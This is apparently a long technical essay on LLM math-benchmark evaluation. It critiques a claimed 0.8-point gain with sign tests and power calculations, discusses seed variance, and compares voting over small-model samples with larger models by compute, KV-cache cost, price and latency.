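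The follow-up is also hard to rely on for other purposes. It gives average token counts for successful runs but no accuracy figures. Evstafev writes that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly only at a temperature of 0.4, which would mean at most 30 successful runs. But the paper gives the average length of those answers as 390.02 tokens, and 30 or fewer whole numbers cannot have that average.

### Program run time and response time

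The 36.7% reduction is in the average run time of the programs that the model wrote, which fell from 1.99 seconds to 1.26. A user also has to wait for the model to generate the program, for any failed attempts, and for whatever the regeneration technique adds, but Evstafev gives no figures for these.

Extra generation time could easily cancel a saving of 0.73 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a 390-token answer takes about eight seconds to generate, and 37 extra tokens would use up the whole saving. A technique that regenerates tokens may well add more than that.

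The saving, about 690 seconds over 945 problems, could also come from very few programs. If the averages include programs that ran until the one-minute limit, a dozen fewer of those would be enough to explain it.

The results don't support Evstafev's suggestion that the technique could be useful where latency matters, because they don't include total response times. Those times depend largely on how many tokens a model generates one after another.

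### Eight problems out of 945

The two scores correspond to 598 and 606 correct answers, so the gain is eight problems. The usual way to judge such a difference starts from the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the model's accuracy on similar problems in general. For an accuracy a measured on n problems, it is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

With a = 0.633 and n = 945, this gives 1.6 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points. A 95% interval for the gain would run from −3.5 to +5.2 points. By contrast, GPT-4o mini's lead over the improved Llama score is 19.6 points, about ten standard errors.

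But both versions of Llama answered the same problems, and some problems are easier than others for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results problem by problem in such cases, because the shared difficulty then cancels out.

For right-or-wrong answers, the exact version of this comparison is the sign test. It ignores every problem on which the two versions had the same result. If the technique has no effect, each of the remaining problems is equally likely to have changed for the better or for the worse, like a coin toss. Suppose that m problems changed and W of them improved, where W is more than half. The two-sided p-value is

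p = 2 · Σ C(m, j) / 2^m, summed over j from W to m

This is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, if the technique does nothing. For a net gain of eight, the probability depends on how many problems changed.

| Problems that changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
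| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 94 | 51 | 43 | 0.47 |
| 220 | 114 | 106 | 0.64 |

The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if the marks changed on 12 or fewer problems, or 1.3% of the set. Evstafev doesn't report how many changed. The paper links to two files of marks, one for the original run and one for the improved run. If they list every problem, anyone could run the significance test.

A change on so few problems is unlikely if the answers involved any randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule that fits most benchmarks. If a model solves a given problem with probability u, the chance that one of two independent answers is right and the other wrong is 2u(1 − u). The values of u usually cluster near 0 and 1, and a beta distribution with parameters a and 1 − a describes them well. Averaging 2u(1 −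 u) over that distribution gives a(1 − a).

At 63.3% accuracy, the rule predicts that 23% of problems, or about 220, would change between two runs of the same model without any new technique. The two scores would then differ by at least eight problems nearly two thirds of the time. The paper doesn't specify Llama's temperature. A low one could reduce the share of problems that change, but even at 10%, a net gain of eight would be unremarkable.

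Grading adds more uncertainty. If Mistral Large misjudged 1% of the outputs, about nine verdicts in each run would be wrong. Some of these errors would affect both runs equally and cancel out, but the rest could produce or hide a 0.8-point gain. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an international network of government evaluators recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Evstafev reports no such check.

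### How many problems a small gain requires

A non-significant result doesn't show that the technique has no effect. A true gain of 0.8 points is possible, but the experiment was too small to detect it. The number of problems needed depends on the size of the gain g and the share d of problems that change:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a true gain of this size in four out of five experiments. With d = 0.10 and g = 0.008, the formula gives about 12,000 problems, which is nearly the whole MATH dataset, including its training problems.

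| True gain | Problems needed if 10% change | Problems needed if 23% change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 310 | 710 |

By the same formula, a test with 945 problems can detect a gain of about 2.9 points if 10% of problems switch between right and wrong, and 4.4 points if 23% do. Many of the voting gains in the Qwen2.5 experiments were larger than that.

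Repeated runs can replace some of the extra problems. Miller splits the variance of a paired difference into two parts. The first comes from randomness in individual answers and is divided by the number of runs. The second, ω², comes from differences between problems in how much the technique really helps, and repeated runs don't reduce it. If the technique helped equally on every problem, ω² would be zero, and about 30 runs of each version on the same 945 problems would give 80% power to detect a 0.8-point gain at the 23% rate. If the true effect varied between problems with a standard deviation above about nine points, no number of runs on 945 problems would be enough to establish a gain on similar problems in general.

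In practice, repeating runs often helps a lot. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the randomness in the model's answers.

### A gain in the easiest level only

Evstafev found that the improvement was concentrated in Level 1, the easiest of the five levels, and that the changes in the other four were not statistically significant. The evidence that the technique works on easy problems is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain, because each level has only 189 problems.

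If all eight extra correct answers came from Level 1, accuracy there rose by 4.2 points. If 14 Level 1 problems changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, the p-value would be 0.12, even before correcting for picking the best of five results. When a technique does nothing, the chance that at least one of five independent levels looks significant at the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Evstafev also split the results by subject and found an improvement in algebra but not in the other six subjects. These seven extra comparisons further raise the chance of a false positive.

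The lack of significant changes in Levels 2 to 5 is also weak evidence that those levels did not improve, since a real but small gain would usually go undetected with 189 problems. Showing that the effect is specific to Level 1 would require comparing the gain there directly with the gain at the other levels. It would be better still to choose Level 1 in advance and test it on new problems. If 10% of problems switched between right and wrong, about 430 would be enough to detect a gain of 4.2 points.

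### Random seeds and 30-problem exams

The seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, and changing it produces a new set of answers from the same model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on math benchmarks, using 20 seeds each. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's table of ten-seed results, the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output have standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 4.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.3 at 7 billion.

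Variation this large can look like progress. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks from further training the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three Open-RS models under the same conditions as the original, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, scored 37.0%. Its 8.3-point lead over the original is about three standard errors with ten runs of each model, but would have been about one with a single run of each, and easy to confuse with luck.

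The standard deviation of the average score falls roughly with the square root of the number of answers sampled per problem. For AIME 2024, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points with eight samples per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports 1.8 points with 16 samples, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 samples and treats differences of a point or less on a 30-problem set as noise. Coverage varies more than the average score does, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for pass@8 in *Stepwise Think-Critique*.

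Self-Refine's gains of 3.3 points at 7B and 6.7 at 14B on AIME 2025 are also uncertain, even though Wang, Liang and colleagues averaged them over five runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5.9 points for single runs of the 7B model on the same exam. If scores vary that much at both sizes, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the gains are 0.9 and 1.8 standard errors. They would be somewhat more certain if the refined answers started from the baseline's own drafts, because luck in the drafts would then affect both scores.

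Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. It can change the accuracy, and Miller shows that it can also turn random variation into larger differences between problems, which repeated runs can't average away. If every run gave identical results, the standard deviation across runs would be zero, but that wouldn't show how the model does on other problems. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that small differences between greedy runs can also change the score in repeated evaluations with the same prompts.

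Scores also depend on the hardware and the evaluation software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B one, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs lowered one 7B model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left a 1.5B model's at 26.6%.

Running more seeds can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, therefore encourages evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark itself or similar questions in general. By Wang's rule, a 29% average over unlimited runs on 30 problems still has a standard error of about six points as an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar problems. Comparing two methods on the same problems removes much,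 but not all, of this uncertainty.

### A minimum standard for reporting a gain

The requirements below combine the statistical advice of Miller and Hochlehnert and colleagues with the equal-cost comparison that regeneration methods need.

- Describe the procedure fully enough for someone else to run it, including the prompts, temperature, token limit and stopping rule.
- Run the baseline and the new method on the same problems, with the same hardware, software and grader.
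- Give the number of problems, how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and a 95% interval for the paired difference.
- On sets as small as the AIME, use at least ten seeds for each version and report the mean and standard deviation. For a voting method, each seed requires a complete new vote on every problem.
- Choose any subgroups before seeing the results, and correct for the number of comparisons.
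- Check a sample of the automatic grades by hand.
- Count all generated tokens and compare the method with a vote that uses as many. A claim about speed needs the time from sending the problem to receiving the final answer.

Mirzaei's Qwen2.5 experiments show that much of this is possible without a graphics processor, and every generated answer is public. To test the grader, Mirzaei wrote the correct answer to every GSM8K and MATH-500 test problem in six formats, and the grader accepted all of them. With 150 questions, the experiments could typically detect differences of five to six points. But each random method ran only once, so the intervals don't include variation between seeds.

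Even a well-established gain in single-sample accuracy may not improve results under majority voting. In an example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of solving each problem and another has a 90% chance, but with enough samples both reach 100% by majority vote.

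## More samples from a small model or one answer from a larger one

Voting over a small model's samples raises accuracy, but switching to a larger model usually does too. A fair comparison requires knowing how many samples from the small model use as much compute as one answer from the larger one.

### The break-even number of samples

To generate a token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The usual estimate, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also uses, is therefore 2 operations per parameter per generated token. A model with P parameters that writes T tokens performs about 2PT operations. Setting the cost of N samples from the small model (S) equal to the cost of one answer from the larger model (L) gives N · 2 · P_S · T_S = 2 · P_L · T_L, or

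N* = (P_L · T_L) / (P_S · T_S)

If both models write answers of the same length, N* is the ratio of their sizes, so one answer from a 12-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as four samples from a 3-billion one. Answer length matters as much as model size. Limite 1B writes almost 30,000 tokens per AIME problem. If a 12-billion model needed only 10,000, N* would be about 4 instead of 12.

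A two-sample vote with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a single sample on every problem. If a larger model has twice the parameters and its answers are equally long, one of its answers takes about as much compute as two small-model samples (N* = 2), so voting doesn't improve the small model's accuracy at equal compute. Voting can begin to compete only when N* is at least 3.

A scorer can choose between two samples, but it adds its own cost. If it has P_V parameters and reads each sample once, the break-even number falls to

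N* = (P_L · T_L) / ((P_S + P_V) · T_S)

If answers are of equal length and the scorer is as large as the larger model, N* falls below 1, meaning that generating and scoring one small-model sample takes more compute than answering the problem with the larger model.

### Three sizes of Qwen2.5

Mirzaei's voting experiments allow a direct comparison because all three Qwen2.5 models answered the same 150 questions per benchmark. On MATH-500, one answer from the 3B model averaged 550 tokens, or about 3.3 trillion operations. Sixteen samples from the 1.5B model totaled 8,636 tokens, or about 26 trillion operations. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the larger model's accuracy with voting, using as much computation as the smaller model's 16 samples.

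| Benchmark | Small model, 16 votes | Larger model, 1 sample | Cost of the 16 votes, in larger-model answers | Larger model, vote at equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5B: 55.8 | 3B: 55.7 | 7.9 | 66.1 |
| MATH-500 | 3B: 69.3 | 7B: 67.9 | 7.0 | about 73.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B: 80.9 | 3B: 84.4 | 7.9 | 88.9 |
| GSM8K | 3B: 89.0 | 7B: 90.1 | 7.2 | about 93 |

On MATH-500, voting over 16 answers makes each small model as accurate as the next size up, but takes seven or eight times as much computation as a single answer from the larger model. On GSM8K, the larger model is more accurate in both pairs and still uses much less computation.

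All four differences between the vote and the single sample are probably within the noise. The largest is 3.5 points, and with 150 questions the experiments typically could not detect differences smaller than five or six points. Mirzaei did not test differences between model sizes, but comparisons on the same questions should have a similar detection limit. The choice of baseline can also change which method scores higher. With greedy decoding, the 7B model scores 88.7% on GSM8K, slightly below the 3B model's vote, while the 3B model scores 61.3% on MATH-500, well above the 1.5B model's vote. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer also helps the vote on MATH-500.

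One answer from the 3B model costs about as much as 2.0 samples from the 1.5B model, and one answer from the 7B model costs as much as 2.2 to 2.3 samples from the 3B model. With two samples, the 1.5B model scores 44.1% on MATH-500, compared with 55.7% for the 3B model.

Someone with a budget for 16 votes from the small model would do better to take about seven or eight from the larger one. The gains for the smaller pair, 10 points on MATH-500 and 8 on GSM8K, are too large to be explained by noise. The gains for the larger pair, about four points each, are smaller than the experiments could reliably detect.

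Comparing the 1.5B model with the 7B model allows a larger vote, since N* is about 4.5. A 1.5B vote that uses roughly as much computation as one 7B answer scores 76.3% on GSM8K and 52.3% on MATH-500. One 7B answer scores 90.1% and 67.9%, about 14 and 16 points higher.

### Larger differences in size

A majority vote over a small model's answers is more likely to be the better choice when the larger model costs much more but is only slightly more accurate. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on all 500 problems of MATH-500. The table gives the accuracy of one greedy answer and of a majority vote. Most of the paper's experiments used budgets of 4 to 256 samples.

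| Qwen2.5 size | One greedy answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 |
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 |

Moving from the 1.5B to the 7B model raises the accuracy of a single answer by 22 points, while the tenfold increase from 7B to 72B adds only seven. The 7B model's vote almost matches one answer from the 72B model, which takes about as much computation as ten 7B samples of the same length. In Mirzaei's experiments, the first eight votes gave the 7B model about 90% of the gain it got from 16. A ten-sample vote from the 7B model would therefore probably come close to the 72B model at equal computation. The 14B model may do slightly better, since its vote scores 85.6% and about five of its samples take as much computation as one 72B answer.

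The same approach fails at the lower end of the size range. The 1.5B model's vote scores more than eight points below a single 7B answer, however much of the budget it uses. So the better choice depends not only on the ratio of model sizes but on how much accuracy the family still gains from additional parameters on the given problems. MATH-500 is easy for the larger Qwen2.5 models, which leaves them little room to outscore the smaller ones. Their advantage may be greater on harder problems.

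### The case for small models

Four projects made larger claims for small models, mostly using a trained scorer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared models at equal numbers of operations. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* (2024) applied the approach to open models, and Liu and colleagues extended it to more scorers and a comparison with a much larger model.

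| Work | Small and larger models | Selector | Problem difficulty | Scorer's cost counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* and a model about 14 times larger | Step scorer, or trained revisions with a scorer | Five groups by the small model's success rate; it does best on the easier ones | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Llemma 7B and 34B | 34B step scorer | GSM8K and MATH-500, with MATH split into levels 1–2 and 3–5 | No |
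| Hugging Face | Llama 1B and 3B, against 8B and 70B | Step scorers with tree search | MATH-500 | No figure in the announcement |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3B and 405B, among others | Step scorers of 1.5B to 72B | Three groups by success rate; also AIME 2024 | Apparently not |

### Counting the cost of training

Snell and colleagues included training in the budget. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, three times as many as generation. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, both models train on D_train tokens, and the larger one generates D_use tokens over its lifetime. If the small model may use k times as much computation for generation as it would need for single answers, the totals are equal when

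6 · P · D_train + k · 2 · P · D_use = M · (6 · P · D_train + 2 · P · D_use)

Solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) · D_train / D_use

With M = 14, the result depends heavily on how much people use the model. Snell and colleagues considered three cases, in which the model generates 0.16, 0.79 and 22 times as many tokens as it was trained on. Under the formula, the small model can use about 258, 63 and 16 times its ordinary computation, respectively.

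A developer deciding which model to train should count the compute used for both training and generating answers. Someone who downloads a finished model uses no compute to train it, so k equals M, or 14. That is close to the heavy-use case, in which the larger model was usually better on hard questions and the small model with extra computation was still better on easy ones. The small model's advantage on harder questions came from the light-use cases, where the compute saved on training was enough to generate hundreds of samples.

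Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a closed Google model that they had trained specially for the task. One version revised its own answers, but it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. They used a scorer or a vote to choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions instead of returning the last one. Prompting an ordinary small model to revise its work would not reproduce this method.

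They also chose a different strategy for each level of question difficulty, which matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64. But they measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 samples per question and did not count that computation. A user with a single new problem would need a way to judge its difficulty with much less computation.

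### Difficulty for the small model

The difficulty of a problem depends on the model. Snell and colleagues sorted MATH questions into five equal groups by how often their small model solved them. None of their methods made much progress on the hardest fifth, as expected, since extra samples are unlikely to include a correct answer when the model rarely produces one.

Beam search became less accurate on the easiest questions as the search budget grew, apparently because it found incorrect solutions that the scorer rated highly. Some of these solutions were only one or two steps long, and others ended in repetitive steps. Beam search did help on questions of medium to high difficulty.

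Liu and colleagues argue that equal-sized difficulty groups are misleading for stronger models, because Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of the MATH-500 problems in more than 80% of attempts. They used fixed limits instead, classing problems as easy if the success rate was above 50%, medium if it was 10 to 50% and hard if it was below 10%. For models under 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search worked better on harder ones. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level.

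Their results also show that a small model can beat a larger one on one benchmark and lose to it on another. With 512 samples per problem, Llama 3.2 1B reached 72.2% on MATH-500, just ahead of one answer from Llama 3.1 405B at 71.4%. On AIME 2024, it solved three of the 30 problems, while the larger model solved seven. The 3B model did better, with 75.6% on MATH-500 and nine AIME problems, but a two-problem lead on such a small set is weak evidence.

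### The missing cost of the scorer

Wu and colleagues compared the number of operations more directly. They found that Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, needed about half as much computation as Llemma-34B to reach similar accuracy. However, they used a 34-billion-parameter scorer with both models and listed the same number of operations for plain and score-weighted votes, so their figures exclude the computation used for scoring.

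Plain votes are the easiest to compare because they involve no scorer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with trillions of operations per problem in brackets.

| Method | Llemma-7B, 32 samples | Llemma-34B, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, plain vote | 41.0 (125) | 39.9 (152) |
| MATH-500, weighted vote | 43.5 (125) | 41.0 (152) |
| GSM8K, plain vote | 80.0 (74) | 84.3 (90) |
| GSM8K, weighted vote | 85.4 (74) | 86.0 (90) |

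The MATH-500 results mildly support using the 7B model, whose plain vote is about a point ahead of the larger model's with 18% less computation. The GSM8K results don't, since the larger model's plain vote is four points ahead there.

When scoring is included, the small model's weighted vote takes 2.4 times as much computation as the larger model's, instead of 18% less. A 7B sample on MATH-500 takes about 3.9 trillion operations to generate, but a 34B scorer takes about 19 trillion to read it. Generating and scoring 32 such samples takes about 735 trillion, compared with about 305 trillion for eight samples from the 34B model.

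Wu and colleagues also tested REBASE, a tree search that samples more next steps from the more promising partial solutions. With 32 solutions, Llemma-7B reached 46.8% on MATH-500, compared with 45.5% for a weighted vote over 256 ordinary samples. Both methods use the scorer, so this is good evidence that the search is efficient. REBASE did better on MATH levels 3 to 5 and about the same on levels 1 and 2. The result doesn't show that the small model needs less compute than a larger one once the scorer is included.

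The best model size also grew with the budget. For the older Pythia models on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues fitted

log₁₀ C = 1.19 · log₁₀ P + 2.03

where C is the number of operations per question and P the best number of parameters. The formula gives about 1.7 billion parameters for a budget of 10 trillion operations and 11 billion for 100 trillion. Small models did best at first, but their accuracy levelled off and larger ones overtook them. These were also weighted votes with the 34B scorer, so counting its cost would shift the fitted line.

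Liu and colleagues' comparison of a 3B model with the 405B model seems to have the same gap. They report 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for the small model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the larger one. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the small model's figure corresponds to about 51 million tokens, or 400 tokens per sample with 256 samples for each of 500 problems. That is a plausible length for a solution, so the figure probably covers only generation.

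If a 7B scorer read every sample once, the small model's total would rise to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, 2.4 times the larger model's. With a 72B scorer, the total would be about 18 times the larger model's. The paper's claimed savings of 100 to 1,000 times come almost entirely from training, where the 405B model used about 225 times as many operations as the small model.

The scorer also has to suit the generator, so a different scorer may not reproduce the best published result. Search with Llama 3.1 8B did worse than majority voting when it used some scorers trained on other models' output, although stronger scorers helped a great deal.

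Hugging Face announced that a 3B Llama model outperformed the 70B one on hard math when given enough "time to think", and credited the combination of step scorers and tree search. "Time to think" is not a measure of total computation. *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp*, which repeated part of the work, found that plain voting sometimes gave slightly more accuracy for the computation used than weighted selection, because scoring many candidates took so many operations. It also found that a suitably sized larger model could be more accurate with a similar or smaller number of operations. With the 8B scorer used there, reading a sample takes about eight times as many operations as generating it with a 1B model.

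These results show that a small model with a good scorer can be more accurate than a far larger model answering once, but they are much weaker evidence that the small model and scorer are cheaper to run.

### Adding the cost of memory traffic

Counting operations leaves out the time and hardware needed to move data. As a model writes, it stores data about earlier tokens in the KV cache and rereads that data for each new token. On modern processors, reading this cache can take longer than the arithmetic. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises earlier work for optimising computation instead of the whole system.

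Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combined both costs in one formula. For N samples of L tokens each, from a prompt of L_in tokens, the cost is

C = 2NPL + 2rND·L_in·L + rND·L² + 2ID·L_in·L + IND·L²

P is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of data the cache stores per token. The factor r reflects how many attention heads share the same stored data. I is the number of operations the processor could perform in the time it takes to read one unit of data, and is used to convert memory traffic into equivalent operations.

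The first term is the usual 2 operations per parameter per token. The next two are the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The last two account for reading the cache, first for the prompt and then for the generated tokens. The fourth term has no N because all N samples can share one reading of the prompt's cache.

The square of L appears because the model rereads the stored data of every earlier token each time it generates a new one. It rereads 999 generated tokens to produce the thousandth and 9,999 to produce the ten-thousandth. Doubling the length of an answer therefore quadruples the attention term. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that this term is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the one for parameter arithmetic in answers longer than 4,096 tokens. It matters much less for answers of 300 to 550 tokens, like those in Mirzaei's experiments.

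Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up another 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same text is only 2.3 times as large, at 8 gigabytes.

The cache grows more slowly than the parameter count because of how designers enlarge a model. Making its layers twice as wide roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because most of them are in weight matrices that double in both height and width. The cache grows with the number of layers and the amount each layer stores per token, and designers can hold that amount constant as they widen the layers. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only about 18%.

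When cache reading dominates the cost, the break-even number becomes

N* ≈ (D_L · T_L²) / (D_S · T_S²)

For equally long answers from the 32B and 0.6B models, N* falls from 53 towards 2.3, which leaves almost no samples to vote over. If the small model also writes longer answers, the comparison becomes even less favorable to it, because cache traffic grows with the square of answer length. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' example, 8,000 tokens from a 14B model are equivalent to about 24,000 from a 4B model if only parameters are counted, but to only about 9,000 if cache traffic is included.

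### The 14B and 7B thresholds

Sadhukhan and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. Up to about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was a better use of additional resources than generating longer answers or more samples. Beyond that size, longer reasoning and extra samples became worthwhile. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models with the same resources, even when those resources were too limited to reach 40% accuracy. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

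For the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the threshold was about 7 billion parameters. The 7B model has an unusually small cache of 1.75 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens. The 14B model needs 6 gigabytes, 3.4 times as much for twice the parameters. The threshold therefore depends on model design, and 14 billion is not a general limit.

The best-of-N results assume a perfect verifier that uses no compute, so they measure coverage, not the accuracy of a vote. This assumption probably favours small models, which often have many problems they solve only occasionally. Voting would miss many of those correct answers. The preference for a 14B model with fewer samples should therefore be at least as strong without a perfect verifier, though Sadhukhan and colleagues did not test this. Their results for long reasoning do not depend on the assumption, because each model answers only once.

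Sparse attention could help small models, though users would need software that supports it. With sparse attention, a model reads only a selected part of its cache for each new token, so the resources it needs grow much more slowly with length. In the experiments, this made the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models competitive over a wider range of budgets. One practical version, which selects parts of the cache in blocks, reached the same accuracy as ordinary attention with about 8.6 times fewer resources.

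The formula also assumes a cloud service that handles many requests together, so that one reading of the model's parameters serves all of them. On a personal computer with one user, the machine may spend most of its time reading parameters, which makes smaller models more attractive, as Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge. Extra samples can also add little time on such a machine if it generates them together, because they share each reading of the parameters. Generating them together doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations.

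### Memory limits and partly active models

The larger model may not fit in memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32B model take up 64 gigabytes, and those of an 8B model take up 16. Compression reduces both figures, but someone with a 24-gigabyte graphics card may still be able to run only the smaller model. Drawing more samples from it is then worth considering, even if the larger model would use less computation.

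Generating many long samples at once can remove the small model's memory advantage. Qwen3-8B needs 4.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens. Sixteen samples of that length need 72 gigabytes of cache, and the model itself takes another 16, for a total of 88. One equally long answer from Qwen3-32B needs about 72 gigabytes, including the model. Generating the small model's samples one after another uses less memory but takes longer.

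Some larger models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their parameters for each token. A small component sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. P in the cost formulas is then the number of active parameters, but memory has to hold all 30 billion.

One answer from this model takes fewer operations than an equally long answer from a fully active 4B model, so N* is less than one, at about 0.75. The 4B model may still be the only option on a small machine, because it takes up about 8 gigabytes before compression, while this model takes up about 60.

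Activating only some of a model's parameters for each token doesn't shrink its KV cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues point out that models that do this cut the parameter arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 20, so reading the cache becomes an even larger share of the total work. For long answers, comparing active parameters therefore overstates how much work these models save.

### From operations to money

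Someone who pays for each token can ignore parameters and use prices directly. If c_S and c_L are the prices per generated token, the break-even number is

N* = (c_L · T_L) / (c_S · T_S)

Suppose a provider charges $0.10 per million generated tokens for a 3B model and $0.20 for a 7B model. At these made-up rates, and with Mirzaei's token counts for MATH-500, a 16-sample vote from the 3B model would cost 88 cents per thousand problems, while one answer per problem from the 7B model would cost 11 cents. N*, the number of 3B samples that cost as much as one 7B answer, is just under 2, so a vote at equal cost can't help.

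Prices may not rise with model size. A provider may charge little for a popular large model because it can process many customers' requests together, or it may charge the same for both models. Input tokens also add to the cost, since the provider may bill the problem again for every sample. Mirzaei's voting runs used 0.22 to 0.37 input tokens per output token. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, input adds roughly 5 to 9% to the cost of the output. Input costs are much higher for methods that require a model to reread several solutions.

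For a rented machine, the cost per token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it generates in an hour. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a machine that generates 2,000 tokens per second across many requests costs about $0.28 per million tokens. If it serves one person at 50 tokens per second, it costs about $11 per million. A small model on an underused machine can therefore cost more per token than a larger model from a busy provider.

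Someone who already owns an idle computer pays mainly for electricity. A machine that draws 300 watts costs 6 cents an hour to run at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At 50 tokens per second, that comes to about $0.33 per million tokens. Sixteen samples would still cost more than one answer from the 7B model at the made-up price above. But the owner may prefer local samples for other reasons, such as privacy, and can reserve a larger model for problems that need it.

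Such cost comparisons can go out of date quickly. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell tenfold in a year, for example, it would halve about every 3.6 months. The price of any particular model can fall more slowly, because the cheapest way to reach a score may involve a new model. But a user who rejected a large model on price last year in favour of a vote over 16 answers from a small model should check again, using same-day prices for both.

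## Waiting time when answers are generated in parallel or in turn

The computation and price of a vote grow with the number of samples, but the waiting time may hardly grow, because one machine can generate many samples at once. A vote can therefore return an answer sooner than a method that uses less computation but generates its answers in turn.

### One read of the weights for several samples

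To generate a token, a processor needs all of the model's active parameters. There are far too many to fit in the fast memory next to its arithmetic units, so it has to read them from main memory again for every token. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. For example, a graphics processor might read 1 trillion bytes and perform 100 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits per parameter, reading a billion parameters takes 1 millisecond, while performing two operations on each takes a total of 0.02 milliseconds.

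Once a block of parameters has arrived, the processor can apply it to the latest token of every sample before fetching the next block. Sixteen samples need 16 times the arithmetic but only one read of the weights. Engineers call this batching. The time to add one token to each of N samples is roughly

t = max( (W + N·K·ℓ) / B , 2·N·P / F )

W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of the KV cache per token, ℓ the current length of each sample and B the memory bandwidth. P is the number of parameters and F the number of operations per second. The first expression is the time it takes to read memory, and the second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic.

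Generation is memory-bound as long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, and each extra sample then adds only the time to read its own cache. If the caches are small, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when N exceeds F·W / (2·P·B), which is 50 samples for the processor above.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A800 graphics processor took less than twice as long to generate 16 answers in parallel as to generate one of the same length. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less because different samples may use different blocks of parameters, in which case fewer of the parameters read from memory are shared between samples.

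### From the prompt to the final answer

Latency covers the whole wait, unlike the program run time that Evstafev measured. For independent samples generated together, it is

latency = prompt processing + longest sample + selection

Prompt processing is usually short for a math problem. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, reading the weights once, and all samples can share the result. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* that all eight models they tested on a phone processed prompts faster than they generated text.

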